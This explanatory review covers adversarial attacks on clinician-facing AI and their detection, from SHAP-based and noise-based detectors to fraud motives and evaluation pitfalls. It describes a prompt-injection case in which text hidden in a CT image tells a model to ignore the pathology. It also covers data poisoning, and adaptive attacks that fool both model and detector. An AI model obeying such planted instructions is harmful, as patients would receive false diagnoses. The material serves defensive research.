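# Explainable detection of adversarial inputs for clinician-facing AI systems

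## Tampered inputs, detectors and explanations

A clinician-facing AI system takes in data about a patient and gives a doctor, nurse or other clinician something to act on, such as a probability of disease, a marked-up scan, a draft note or an answer to a question. Like other machine-learning systems, it can give wrong results when someone deliberately alters its input. Computer scientists call the altered input *adversarial* and the change itself, which is often too small for a person to see, a *perturbation*. Researchers have built programs that try to detect altered inputs before a clinician relies on the result, and a few also try to tell the clinician what looked wrong. The work draws on computer security, explainable AI (methods for showing what a model's output depends on) and studies of how doctors respond to a machine's advice.

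### From the scanner to the radiologist

An X-ray machine records a chest X-ray as a grid of brightness values, and the hospital stores the file in its image archive, usually known as PACS (picture archiving and communication system). A copy then goes to the AI. In NHS England's *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Platform Pilot*, hospitals send images from their local systems to a shared platform, which forwards each one to an AI product suited to the disease, body part and type of scan. The product returns an interpreted image. Before the model runs, software usually resizes the image to fixed dimensions and puts its pixel values on a standard scale (Durak, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues, 2026, *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*). The radiologist then sees the X-ray beside the model's output, which may be a label and a percentage or a coloured overlay.

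Someone could alter the image at almost any point on this route. A physical mark on the equipment would affect every image the machine takes. An intruder in the archive could overwrite a stored file, and one who controlled the link to the AI platform could change the copy in transit. The University of East Anglia's *How chaos theory could turn every NHS scan into its own fortress* lists suppliers' software, outdated radiology equipment and data exchange between hospital trusts as common ways that intruders get into hospital networks.

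Where an image is altered affects what the radiologist can notice. An image altered in the archive reaches both the radiologist and the model, but if it is altered between the archive and the model, the radiologist still sees the clean original. Comparing the two files would then expose the tampering. One early proposal was for the scanner to store a hash of each image, a short fingerprint computed from the file that no longer matches if anyone changes a pixel. A hash doesn't protect against a mark on the equipment, because the first file already contains the alteration.

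### Images, records and text

*Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an exact definition of an adversarial image. The altered image is x̂ = x + δ, where x is the original and δ the perturbation. It is adversarial if the model's answer f(x̂) differs from the correct label y while the distance d(x, x̂) stays within a small limit ε. The survey mostly measures distance by the largest change to any single pixel. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.004 lets each pixel change by at most about one step of an ordinary 8-bit image.

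Patient records fit this scheme less well. A record is a table of ages, laboratory values, diagnoses and billing codes, and many of its entries cannot change by a small fraction. An altered potassium level also has to look plausible beside the rest of the chart. A provider might also deliberately mislead a payment algorithm by choosing billing codes that are each truthful but together produce an unusually high figure.

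Text comes in discrete words, so anyone who reads a clinical note closely can usually see a change to it. The change may be a planted falsehood, such as a test result the patient never had, or an instruction to the model. Behrends's *Poisoned pixels, phishing, prompt injection* reports an example from the 2026 European Congress of Radiology in which text hidden in an abdominal CT image instructs the model to ignore the pathology and describe the organ as healthy. Such instructions can work because language models take in instructions and data as one stream of natural language, as a speaker points out in AuntMinnieEurope's *When your AI reads the ransom note*. Language models that accept images are also vulnerable to pixel changes, and *No Evidence of Disease* addresses this danger in models that draft chest CT reports.

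Poisoning is a different attack, in which someone corrupts a model's training data. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* describes a hypothetical insider who adds about 250 bad images to a training set of a million, causing the model to miss early lung cancers in some groups of patients. The X-rays later given to that model may be genuine, so a program that looks for altered inputs would find nothing.

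### Why tiny changes add up

An invisible change to an image can reverse a model's diagnosis. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation that needs only a linear model, the simplest kind of classifier. Such a model multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds the results to get a score s. A standard formula, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), then turns the score into a probability.

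Let the X-ray have 50,000 pixels, roughly a 224-by-224 grid, and let every weight have size 0.01, some positive and some negative. Suppose the untouched image scores −1, a 27% probability of disease. Now raise every pixel with a positive weight by 0.004 and lower every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change adds 0.004 × 0.01 = 0.00004 to the score, which is nothing much. But there are 50,000 of them and they all push the same way:

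50,000 × 0.01 × 0.004 = 2

The score goes from −1 to +1 and the probability from 27% to 73%. In general, the shift in the score equals the step size times the average size of a weight times the number of pixels, so an attacker can shift the score further with the same step size when an image has more pixels, if the weights stay the same size.

The small changes have a large effect because their directions are chosen so that the shifts in the score add up. If each pixel moved up or down by 0.004 at random, the shifts would nearly cancel. The score would typically shift by about 0.009, and the 27% would move by about a fifth of a percentage point. Turning one pixel from fully black to fully white would shift the score by 0.01 at most. A model can therefore cope well with a grainy scan and still fail on a perturbation fainter than the grain.

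Hospitals' models are deep neural networks, which are not linear, and how far the explanation applies to them is disputed. Goodfellow and colleagues held that such networks behave linearly enough for the same sum to apply. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption and found that an image and its adversarial version lie in different linear regions of the network, with more bends along the attack direction than along a random one. A rival account, summarised by Dong and colleagues, is that models learn patterns that help predict the label but are fragile and meaningless to humans. The arithmetic above is best read as showing how small changes can accumulate, not as a full theory of deep networks.

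The vulnerability is well established. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* reports that perturbations of size 0.004, the same step as in the example, cut the accuracy of cancer-image classifiers to 25.6% on CT, 23.9% on mammograms and 6.4% on MRI.

### Who would do this, and has anyone?

Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) gave the best-known account of why someone would attack medical AI in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, and they focused mainly on money. The United States spent about $3.3 trillion on healthcare in 2016, and one estimate they cite put medical fraud at up to $272 billion in 2011. They expected insurers to start requiring an algorithm's confirmation before paying a claim, and regulators to let algorithms measure the results of drug trials. Each change would give someone a reason to cheat. A dermatologist paid per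 operation could alter photographs of borderline moles so that the insurer's model approves surgery. A drug company could alter chest scans so that tumours appear to respond to its product. An insurer could alter mildly abnormal eye images to avoid paying for treatment.

The attackers in these examples are mostly insiders who handle the images as part of their work, so a hospital firewall would not stop them. Finlayson and colleagues also gave reasons why medicine is vulnerable. Specialists often disagree about borderline cases, which makes a wrong answer hard to spot. Developers tend to start from the same few pre-trained networks, and an attack on one model often works on another of the same design. Hospital software takes years to replace. X-rays are nearly as individual as fingerprints, so a fraudster who submits another patient's X-ray risks discovery, but a perturbed X-ray still shows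 the right patient's anatomy.

They supported the argument with experiments on three kinds of image. Their model for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) correctly classified 94.9% of unaltered chest X-rays. An attack that used full knowledge of the model reduced its accuracy to zero, and the model's average confidence in those wrong answers was 100%. An attack prepared on a separately trained model and then applied to this one reduced accuracy to 15.1%.

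Researchers have since added motives that have little to do with billing. In The Straits Times' *Fake X-rays created by AI fool radiologists*, Mickael Tordjman of the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai pointed to lawsuits based on a fabricated fracture and to hackers who insert false images to change diagnoses or spread chaos.

No confirmed attack of this kind on a clinical AI system had turned up by late 2026. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a reference document from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) describe real-world attacks on face recognition, phishing detection and malware detection systems, none of them clinical. In the phishing case, attackers got past a commercial detector by cropping, masking and blurring images rather than by mathematical optimisation, which is a reason to focus less on invisible noise.

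The closest medical evidence concerns weaknesses that researchers found before any known attacker did. HiddenLayer (2026), a security company, says its staff took two hours to find a way to get hidden instructions into an AI documentation assistant that records visits for more than two million patients a week. This vendor's account describes a vulnerability, not harm to a patient. AI Security Wire's *Incident Report* describes an attack on chest X-ray software at an NHS trust in May 2026, but the web page is unsigned and names neither the trust nor the software's maker, so it cannot count as a documented case.

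The absence of reported cases is weak reassurance, because an alteration that nobody can see may also go unreported. According to the National Law Review's summary, the US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance on AI-enabled devices already lists inputs crafted to deceive a model among the threats that manufacturers should manage.

### Detecting, explaining, and explaining a warning

Suppose the altered X-ray from the worked example, now scored at 73%, reaches a radiologist. The radiologist would benefit from knowing whether someone has altered the image. A *detector* is a program, separate from the diagnostic model, that checks for such changes. Dong and colleagues treat detection as a yes-or-no classification with its own training and errors. Even a perfect detector doesn't give the radiologist a correct diagnosis.

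Explaining the diagnosis is a separate task. A radiologist who wants to know why the model gave 73% will usually get a *feature attribution*, which scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. For an image, software can show the scores as a *heat map*, a coloured overlay. For a patient record, it can list them beside each value, often using SHAP, a family of methods based on a rule from game theory for sharing credit. An accurate heat map of the altered X-ray would show which areas produced the false score. Those areas might well be in the lung, where a doctor would expect disease, so the map would give no hint of tampering. Attackers can also manipulate the heat map itself.

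A *flag* is a warning to the clinician that an input may be altered or an output unreliable, and it may need an explanation of its own. A bare flag, such as "Probability of tampering: 96%", gives no reason, so the radiologist can only believe or ignore it. An *explained flag* includes what triggered the warning, in a form that somebody in the hospital can check. An example is "The file that reached the model differs from the file that the scanner saved", which can be checked by opening both files.

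People confuse these tasks partly because some detectors use explanations of the diagnosis. They compute feature attributions for each input and look for unusual patterns in them. This is called *explanation-based detection*, but the clinician may still get only a single number with no explanation.

Durak and colleagues also distinguish between plausible and faithful explanations, whether of a diagnosis or of a flag. An explanation is plausible if it matches what a clinician expects, and faithful if it reflects the computation the software performed. A clinician can judge plausibility by looking at the explanation, but checking faithfulness takes separate tests because an unfaithful explanation can look exactly like a faithful one.

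### Other reasons for a wrong answer

A model can misread an X-ray that nobody has tampered with. The patient may have moved, the scanner may differ from those that produced the training images, or the training data may have hardly covered the patient's anatomy or disease. A model can also be wrong about a good image of a typical patient. Durak and colleagues give the example of pneumothorax models that learned to rely on the chest drain used to treat the condition. Such a model is liable to miss untreated patients. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review, lists malicious use alongside varying image acquisition, missing values, unfamiliar data and corrupted input as failures that developers should test for.

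The clinician's next step depends on the cause. A poor scan calls for a repeat. An unusual patient calls for setting the model's output aside and perhaps asking a specialist. An ordinary error calls for overruling the model and telling its maker. An attack calls for all of these precautions and a security investigation, since every other image that came by the same route is now in doubt. A flag that reads only "unreliable" is enough to make a doctor look again, but it does not identify which of these problems the hospital has.

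The model's confidence is a poor guide to whether an input has been tampered with. Methods for estimating uncertainty can identify unfamiliar images, as Durak and colleagues explain, but a high probability does not prove that the answer is reliable. The models that Finlayson and colleagues attacked were most confident when they were wrong.

### How to judge a detector

A detector's *sensitivity* is the share of altered inputs that it flags, and its *false-positive rate* is the share of unaltered inputs that it flags. Most detectors give each input a score and flag those above a threshold that somebody has to choose. Lowering the threshold raises both sensitivity and the false-positive rate. Researchers often summarise performance across all thresholds as the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen altered input higher than a randomly chosen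 unaltered one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

When altered images are rare, even a low false-positive rate can make most of a detector's flags wrong. If a hospital took 10,000 X-rays, ten of them altered, a detector with 90% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate would catch nine of the ten. It would also flag about 500 unaltered images, so fewer than two flags in a hundred would be correct. Laboratory tests often use equal numbers of altered and unaltered images, and in such a test about 95% of the same detector's flags would be correct.

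Sensitivity also depends on what the attacker knows. An *adaptive attacker* knows about the detector or explanation tool and looks for an alteration that fools the diagnostic model and the detector at once. Vassilev and colleagues insist on testing against such attackers because earlier defences did so badly. One pair of researchers got past ten published detection methods, and another team defeated 13 defences. Sensitivity measured against an attacker unaware of the detector is therefore, at best, an upper limit on the sensitivity a hospital could expect against an adaptive one.

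## Detecting altered X-rays and patient records from feature attributions

An attack can leave an X-ray looking the same to a radiologist, but it has to change the model's calculation, which feature attributions describe. In *Attack-agnostic Adversarial Detection on Medical Data Using Explainable Machine Learning*, Watson and Al Moubayed (2021) used these attributions to detect altered chest X-rays and patient records. They computed SHAP values for each input and trained a second model to recognise unusual values. They describe their method as the first adversarial detector to work on electronic health records.

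### Sharing credit between features

SHAP values are estimates of Shapley values, a way of dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. In a medical model the features, such as a blood pressure reading or a pixel, take the place of the players, and the model's output takes the place of the payoff. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|N| − |S| − 1)! / |N|! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

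where the sum runs over every group S of features that leaves out i. N is the full set of features, |S| and |N| are the numbers of features in S and N, and f(S) is the model's output when it has only the features in S. The second bracket is the change in the output when i joins the group. The first is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. The Shapley value is therefore the average change that i makes over every order in which the features could arrive.

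A model might use two entries, A and B, to estimate a patient's risk of dying. Its output is 0.2 with neither entry, 0.5 with A alone, 0.3 with B alone and 0.9 with both. A adds 0.3 if it is entered first and 0.6 if it is entered second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.45. B adds 0.1 or 0.4, which gives 0.25. The two values sum to 0.7, the change from 0.2 to 0.9. Separately, A and B would add a total of only 0.4. The other 0.3 appears only when the model has both entries, and the Shapley formula splits it equally between them.

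Most models cannot run with an entry missing, so the software fills the gap with values from other patients, known as background data. The attributions therefore depend partly on who those patients are. Calculating them exactly is also infeasible for most medical data. A record with 62 entries has more than two billion billion groups of other entries to try for each entry, and an X-ray has tens of thousands of pixels.

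Watson and Al Moubayed approximated SHAP values with GradientSHAP, which picks random points between a background image and the patient's image, measures how strongly the output responds to each pixel at those points, and multiplies that response by the difference in the pixel's brightness between the two images. The result can be hard for a person to read. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review, warns that SHAP values for raw pixels can look noisy or biologically implausible, and still rates this use as experimental.

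### Why an attack scatters the attributions

Watson and Al Moubayed found that the important pixels formed clusters in the chest on genuine X-rays but were scattered across the image on attacked versions of the same X-rays.

The linear model from the previous section may explain why. In that model, a pixel's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between its brightness and the background average. The margins of an X-ray look much the same in every patient, so this difference is close to zero and the margins get almost no attribution, whatever their weights. The heart and lungs vary more, so they get most of the attribution. The attack in the example adds 0.00004 to every pixel's attribution, including those at the margins. If half of the 50,000 pixels lie outside the chest, they account for 1 point of the 2-point rise in the score, although they contain no evidence of disease.

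In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) attacked deep networks that read eye, chest and skin images. They drew heat maps with Grad-CAM, a method that marks the regions the last image-processing layer responds to most. In medical images, the attack moved the highlighted area from the lesion to places irrelevant to the diagnosis. In a photograph of a cat, it moved the area from the ear to the face, which is still part of the cat. Ma and colleagues think the results differ because a network's internal response to a medical image is simple and covers a small area, so a distortion elsewhere stands out.

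The attacks they used came from research on everyday photographs and took no account of anatomy. They also pointed out that an attack concentrated on the diseased region might produce internal features that look normal, and so fool both the detector and the model.

*When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning* (Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai, 2019) gives another account, based on the theory that models use both robust patterns, such as a car's wheels, and fragile ones that people cannot see. On this theory, a small perturbation can change only the fragile patterns, so the attributions for an altered input should give them more weight than usual. The researchers computed SHAP values for the neurons in a late layer of the network, which respond to higher-level patterns than single pixels. For a picture of a car altered to be classified as a cat, the values looked like a mixture of those for cars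 and those for cats.

### From attributions to a flag

In Watson and Al Moubayed's system, the diagnostic model reads an X-ray, and GradientSHAP then gives each pixel a value in each of three colour channels, about 150,000 numbers for a 224-by-224-pixel image. The software puts these numbers on a standard scale and passes them to the detector, which never receives the X-ray itself.

The simplest way to train such a detector is supervised training, in which it is given the SHAP values of many inputs, each labeled as genuine or attacked. Watson and Al Moubayed built two supervised detectors. SHAP-MLP is a small general-purpose neural network, and SHAP-Conv is a convolutional network, a type designed to detect local patterns in images. Both can learn whatever distinguishes the attack in their training data, including details peculiar to that attack.

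The alternative is to train only on genuine inputs and treat anything unfamiliar as suspect. The researchers did this with an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then rebuilds the input from them. An autoencoder trained on SHAP values from genuine inputs should rebuild such values well, but rebuild those from attacked inputs badly. The *reconstruction error* is the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt values.

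In an invented example, the software adds up the attributions over the heart, the lungs and the rest of the image. A genuine image has totals of 0.50, 0.15 and 0.05, which the autoencoder reconstructs as 0.48, 0.16 and 0.04. The reconstruction error is (0.0004 + 0.0001 + 0.0001) / 3 = 0.0002. An attacked image has totals of 0.20, 0.20 and 0.30. The autoencoder was never trained on images with so much attribution outside the heart and lungs, and it produces 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10. The error is (0.04 + 0 + 0.04) / 3, or about 0.027, which is more than a hundred times the error for the genuine image.

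Finally, Watson and Al Moubayed trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier, to distinguish genuine inputs from attacked ones by their errors. The method therefore needs some attacked examples, but only to set the error threshold for flagging an input. They tested an ordinary autoencoder (SHAP-AE) and a variational one (SHAP-VAE), which represents each input as a range of possible codes instead of a single code.

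### Three datasets and three attacks

The X-rays came from MIMIC-CXR, which contains 377,110 chest images taken at a Boston hospital between 2011 and 2016. The diagnostic model, a widely used network called DenseNet-121, was trained to detect cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. Software extracted the training labels from radiologists' reports, and its cardiomegaly labels matched a radiologist's for 95% of a sample of 687 images. The researchers counted uncertain mentions as positive and dropped X-rays whose reports did not mention the condition. The model classified 82% of unaltered images correctly.

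Two standard attacks, PGD and C&W, were used to alter the pixels of the model's input images. PGD limits the largest change to any single pixel, while C&W keeps the combined size of all the changes small. The PGD attack ran until the model gave a wrong answer, so the model's accuracy on those images was 0% by design.

The experiments on patient records used a model called RETAIN, which reads a patient's history from the latest visit backwards. On MIMIC-III, a database of 53,423 adult admissions to intensive care at a Boston hospital, RETAIN predicted with 81% accuracy whether patients would die. On the Henan-Renmin dataset, which has 62 entries for each of 110,300 patients, it identified high blood pressure with 73% accuracy. LAVA, an attack designed for health records, reduced these figures to 43% and 44%. It changes as few entries as it can and avoids those where an expert would easily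 notice a change.

The detectors were tested on equal numbers of genuine and attacked cases, so guessing would score 50%.

### Two rival methods

Watson and Al Moubayed compared their detectors with two earlier ones. The first, kernel density, comes from *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (2017) and uses no attributions. A network turns each image into a list of numbers, z, in its last hidden layer, and genuine images of the same class tend to have similar lists. The method measures how crowded the neighbourhood of a new image x is:

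KD(x) = average of exp( −‖z(x) − z(x′)‖² / σ² )

The average covers the training images x′ in the class the model predicts for x, and σ sets how close an image must be to x to count. A close image contributes almost 1 and a distant one almost 0. A low average means that x has few close neighbours in that class and may have been altered.

The other method, ML-LOO, does use attributions. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ML-LOO*, scored each feature by leaving it out:

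φᵢ = f(x) − f(x without i)

Here f is the probability that the model assigns to its chosen answer. In the example with two entries, removing A lowers the output from 0.9 to 0.3 and removing B lowers it from 0.9 to 0.5, so the scores are 0.6 and 0.4. They sum to 1.0, more than the 0.7 that the entries contribute together, because both scores include the part of the contribution that requires both entries.

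ML-LOO measures how spread out the scores are, regardless of where the high ones lie. It uses the interquartile range, the distance between the score a quarter of the way up the ranking and the score three quarters of the way up. Yang and colleagues found that scores were more spread out for attacked photographs than for genuine ones. They suspect that attacks push an image into an unstable region near the boundary between two answers, where small changes matter more.

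If that is right, an attacker could avoid detection by pushing the image well past the boundary, until the model is confident in its wrong answer. Yang and colleagues found that the spread at the output was a poor signal for such images, but the spread at neurons in the network's middle layers still helped reveal them. ML-LOO therefore combines measurements of the spread from several layers. On small photographs attacked with C&W at varying levels of confidence, it had an AUC of 0.84, while three other detectors, one based partly on kernel density, scored between 0.62 and 0.65. But leaving out one pixel at a time takes about 50,000 runs of the model for a 224-by-224-pixel image, which Watson and Al Moubayed consider impractical for X-rays.

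### What the detectors caught

The table shows the share of cases each detector classified correctly in Watson and Al Moubayed's tests. For the last two columns, each detector was tested on an attack it had not been trained on.

| Detector | Intensive-care records | Henan records | X-rays, C&W | X-rays, PGD | Trained on PGD, tested on C&W | Trained on C&W, tested on PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
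| SHAP-MLP (supervised) | 77% | 81% | 100% | 99% | 58% | 46% |
| SHAP-Conv (supervised) | – | – | 100% | 100% | 55% | 65% |
| SHAP-AE (autoencoder) | 65% | 53% | 79% | 79% | 77% | 79% |
| SHAP-VAE (variational autoencoder) | 66% | 53% | 85% | 88% | 86% | 88% |
| Kernel density | 67% | 67% | 84% | 83% | 72% | 66% |
| ML-LOO | – | – | 71% | 78% | 71% | 71% |

SHAP-Conv made no errors on the attack it was trained on but did little better than guessing on the other. It had evidently learned to recognize one attack rather than tampering in general. But Fidel and colleagues trained another supervised detector on many attacks, leaving one out each time, and it reached an AUC of about 0.97 on the omitted attack. They used small images of objects and handwritten digits, so the result may not carry over to X-rays, but training on a wider mix of attacks probably helps.

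The variational autoencoder scored between 85% and 88% on X-rays against both attacks. This is the best evidence for the method, but both attacks make small changes to pixels. Research on chest X-ray attacks also favors such changes, according to *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026), which instead alters images with a generative model. Images altered that way may not scatter the attributions as small pixel changes do.

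In their abstract, Watson and Al Moubayed claim to improve on earlier detectors by over 10% in all settings. The table roughly supports this only if one picks different SHAP detectors for different columns. The variational autoencoder beat kernel density by just 1 and 5 percentage points on familiar attacks, but by a much more useful 14 and 22 points on unfamiliar ones.

Ma and colleagues had reported much better results for kernel density, with an AUC above 99% on chest X-rays against every attack they tried. Their model detected collapsed lungs and had a different design, which may explain some of the gap. The measures also differ, since AUC reflects only how the detector ranks images and accuracy depends on a fixed threshold. If a new attack shifts all the scores, the ranking can stay nearly perfect while the old threshold misclassifies most images. A hospital would have to set its threshold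 before encountering the attack, so the accuracy figures better reflect how the detector would be used there.

Accuracy is also limited because it combines missed attacks and false alarms in one number. A detector with 88% accuracy could wrongly flag 12% of genuine images, far fewer, or as many as 24%. Watson and Al Moubayed do not report the two error rates separately, although the false-positive rate largely determines whether a detector is usable when attacks are rare.

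### Why records were harder

Results were much weaker on patient records than on X-rays. SHAP-MLP did best, with 77% on the intensive-care data and 81% on the Henan data. The autoencoders scored 65% and 66% on the first dataset and 53% on the second, which is barely above guessing. They did worse than kernel density on both datasets. The autoencoders, the version of the method that can handle unfamiliar attacks, therefore worked only on X-rays.

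The figures of 77% and 81% also call for caution, since the researchers tried only one attack on records. On X-rays, the same type of detector fell from 99% to 58% when the attack changed, and there is no reason to expect a smaller drop on records.

Watson and Al Moubayed attribute the difficulty partly to LAVA, which chooses which entries to change by their importance to the model and so disturbs the SHAP values less than the pixel attacks do. The data may also contribute. In a chest X-ray, the attributions for an enlarged heart should fall in roughly the same place for every patient. In patient records, kidney results may dominate the prediction for one patient and an old diagnosis for the next, so unusual attributions often reflect an unusual patient rather than tampering.

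### Unusual attributions without an attack

An autoencoder trained on genuine attributions flags any that differ from them, whether or not an attack caused the difference. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, measured how attributions vary on unaltered X-rays. They trained two models on images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and tested them on images from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. For each finding, they divided the share of the attribution that fell on the chest by the share of the image that the chest covers. An attribution spread evenly over the image would give a value of 1.

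One of the models was a DenseNet-121, the design that Watson and Al Moubayed used. When it reported a finding, its Grad-CAM maps concentrated on the chest, with typical values of the attribution measure between 1.55 and 1.67. But the values were about the same for correct and incorrect findings. For separating the two, the measure had an AUC of 0.48 at NIH, 0.49 at Stanford and 0.62 in Hanoi. The model's confidence had a higher AUC at all three sites, and adding the attribution measure to it never raised the AUC by more than 0.011. A radiologist can therefore infer almost nothing about whether a finding is correct from a heat map centred on the chest.

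This does not contradict the detection results, because an attack disturbs attributions in ways that an ordinary mistake may not. But a detector of scattered attributions would miss most ordinary errors, so an unflagged prediction could still be wrong.

The second problem is that attributions change with the hospital. For five of the six findings that Chapagai and colleagues could compare, the DenseNet's maps were less concentrated on the chest at Stanford than at NIH. For an enlarged heart, the typical concentration fell by 0.23. Watson and Al Moubayed trained and tested their X-ray detectors on images from a single Boston hospital, so an autoencoder trained on those images might reconstruct genuine attributions badly at another hospital and flag them. Attributions also depend on the model's design. The second model in the 2026 study, a vision transformer, produced nearly uniform Grad-CAM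 maps even on unaltered images, so scatter in those maps would be a poor sign of tampering.

Attributions can also change when an attack fails to change the model's prediction. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), a study of programs that detect phishing and network intrusions, found that one attack hardly ever changed a tree-based model's predictions but shifted its SHAP values substantially. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) treats such shifts as a possible early warning, because they often appear before accuracy drops. A flag raised by a failed attack is useful to a hospital's security staff, but it may lead a doctor to throw out a correct result.

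### Later work and a failed replication

The most similar recent methods are outside medicine. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting* (2025) applies nearly the same design to network traffic, training an autoencoder on the SHAP values of clean data. In radiology, *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) compares predictions before and after perturbing the image, without using attributions.

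Another explanation-based detector, AmI, proved hard to reproduce, which is a reason to test all such detectors independently. AmI dates from 2018 and was designed for face recognition. It strengthens the neurons that respond to features people recognise, such as eyes and noses, weakens the others, and flags an image if the model's answer changes. In *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, Ma and Ye (2025) could not reproduce the published results with the default settings. On one attack, AmI detected 19% of altered images, compared with the reported 97%. They matched the published figures only by changing one setting, using different values for different attacks. Results also varied with the operating system and the software library.

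The original test set for AmI contained no genuine images, so it could not be used to measure false alarms. Figures from Ma and Ye suggest the detector may raise many. They ran 6,705 images from an attack program through the detector with the setting adjusted. It flagged all 1,320 that had fooled the face model, but also 4,948 (92%) of the 5,385 that the model had still identified correctly. Because it flagged nearly every image, catching all the successful attacks is little evidence that it can distinguish them from other images.

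Watson and Al Moubayed did include genuine cases in their tests, and they published their code. But they too searched for the settings that gave the best results, so their figures need confirmation on other data.

Neither Watson and Al Moubayed nor Fidel and colleagues tested an adaptive attacker. Watson and Al Moubayed left for future work an attack that tries to keep the SHAP values normal while changing the diagnosis. Such an attack is realistic, since researchers have deliberately manipulated explanations before, and *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) describes Grad-CAM and similar methods as particularly susceptible to such manipulation.

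### A yes or a no

A clinician using the method would get only a yes or no answer about whether an input had been altered. The paper includes heat maps for its readers, but no clinician saw them or used them to make a decision in an experiment.

Showing the heat map beside the flag would not explain the flag. The map describes how the diagnostic model reached its answer, but the flag comes from the detector, a separate network with its own calculation. A radiologist might see scattered colours and assume that they triggered the warning, when the detector had responded to a faint regularity in the numbers. SHAP-Conv's perfect score on one attack and near-failure on the other suggest that it relied on a regularity of this kind.

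It is also not entirely clear from Watson and Al Moubayed's paper what a positive result means. They write that their supervised detectors also try to label genuine images as adversarial if the diagnostic model misread them, which would merge tampering with ordinary error. But the model misread 18% of genuine X-rays, and a detector is very unlikely to catch every one of those mistakes, so the scores of 100% probably count only attacked images as adversarial.

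Of the X-rays that the autoencoder-based detectors got wrong, 40% showed an enlarged heart, compared with 29% of the whole dataset. If the test images had the same mix as the dataset, an X-ray with an enlarged heart was about 1.6 times as likely to be misclassified as one without. The diagnostic model is meant to find these patients. The paper first describes the errors as attacks that the detector missed, then as images that it wrongly called adversarial. A patient could be left with a false result if the detector missed an attack, or have a correct result doubted if it raised a false alarm. Watson and Al Moubayed attribute the uneven errors to the imbalance between X-rays with and without enlarged hearts in the data, which would also have made one group harder for the original model to classify.

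### What an explained flag would have to show

The autoencoder's output could help explain why an input was flagged. The software calculates a reconstruction error for each pixel before averaging the errors into one number, so it could display where the attributions differed most from their reconstruction. Watson and Al Moubayed did not test such a display.

A map of errors would not show the radiologist how unusual they are. A better flag might read: "60% of the evidence for an enlarged heart lies outside the chest. In 99 of 100 unaltered images from this scanner, the figure is below 25%." These numbers are invented, but a hospital could calculate real ones. It would need to use its own images because attributions vary so much between hospitals.

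The detector's explanation would also need to give the real reason it flagged an input. *A Review of Machine Learning Approaches to Eye Disease Detection* distinguishes attribution, which shows where a model attends, from methods that probe what determines its decision, such as counterfactual explanations, which identify the smallest change that would reverse the decision. Developers could apply this method to the detector by replacing the suspicious attributions with typical ones and running it again, and if it still flagged the input, the explanation would be wrong.

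*FeatureLens* (2025) comes closer to this than the medical work does. Its detector uses a short list of measurable image properties, and SHAP shows which of them led to its classification of a particular image. Fine-grained texture and abrupt changes in brightness contribute most. The explanation is meant for security audits, and a radiologist could do little with it. A hospital's imaging physicist might be able to check it against other scans from the same machine.

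For a patient record, the flag could identify the suspicious entry. A doctor who reads "The potassium result supplied most of the predicted risk, which is unusual given this patient's other results" would know to look up the value in the laboratory's own system. *EnsembleSHAP* (2026) goes further for text. It guarantees that the words it reports as important will include at least a certain share of the altered ones, provided that the attacker changed only a limited number. The guarantee weakens as that number grows. It also applies only to models that combine many predictions, each made from a random subset of the features, so hospitals could not simply add it to the models they have.

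Even a faithful explanation of unusual attributions would not prove that someone altered the file. A pacemaker, a badly positioned patient or a new scanner might produce the same warning, and Watson and Al Moubayed did not test their detectors on such cases separately. Until someone does, the warning should describe the attributions as unusual, avoid the word "tampering", and direct the reader to the scanner's original file for comparison.

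## Flagging scans whose diagnosis changes when noise is added

A detector can work from the diagnosis alone, without feature attributions. In *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska add slight random noise to a scan, run the diagnostic model again, and flag the scan if the prediction changes too much. A genuine scan should get much the same diagnosis after the noise is added, whereas a diagnosis that depends on a faint perturbation may change. The method needs no second network, and the reason for a flag can be stated in one sentence, unlike with the attribution-based detectors.

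### Eight noisy copies and a threshold

The models in the study give each scan a number p between 0 (healthy) and 1 (diseased). The software adds a random amount to every pixel, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation ε. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the best general setting for ε was 0.03. The software does this eight times and takes the median, so that one unlucky draw cannot trigger a flag. The test then measures the difference

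t = p(scan) − p(scan with noise)

To learn how much movement is normal, the researchers compute t for clean images and set the threshold at twice its standard deviation:

θ = 2 × std(t)

If t followed a normal distribution, choosing 2 would mean that about 5% of genuine scans move further than θ and are falsely flagged. A hospital that wanted fewer false alarms could choose a higher number, but it would miss more attacks.

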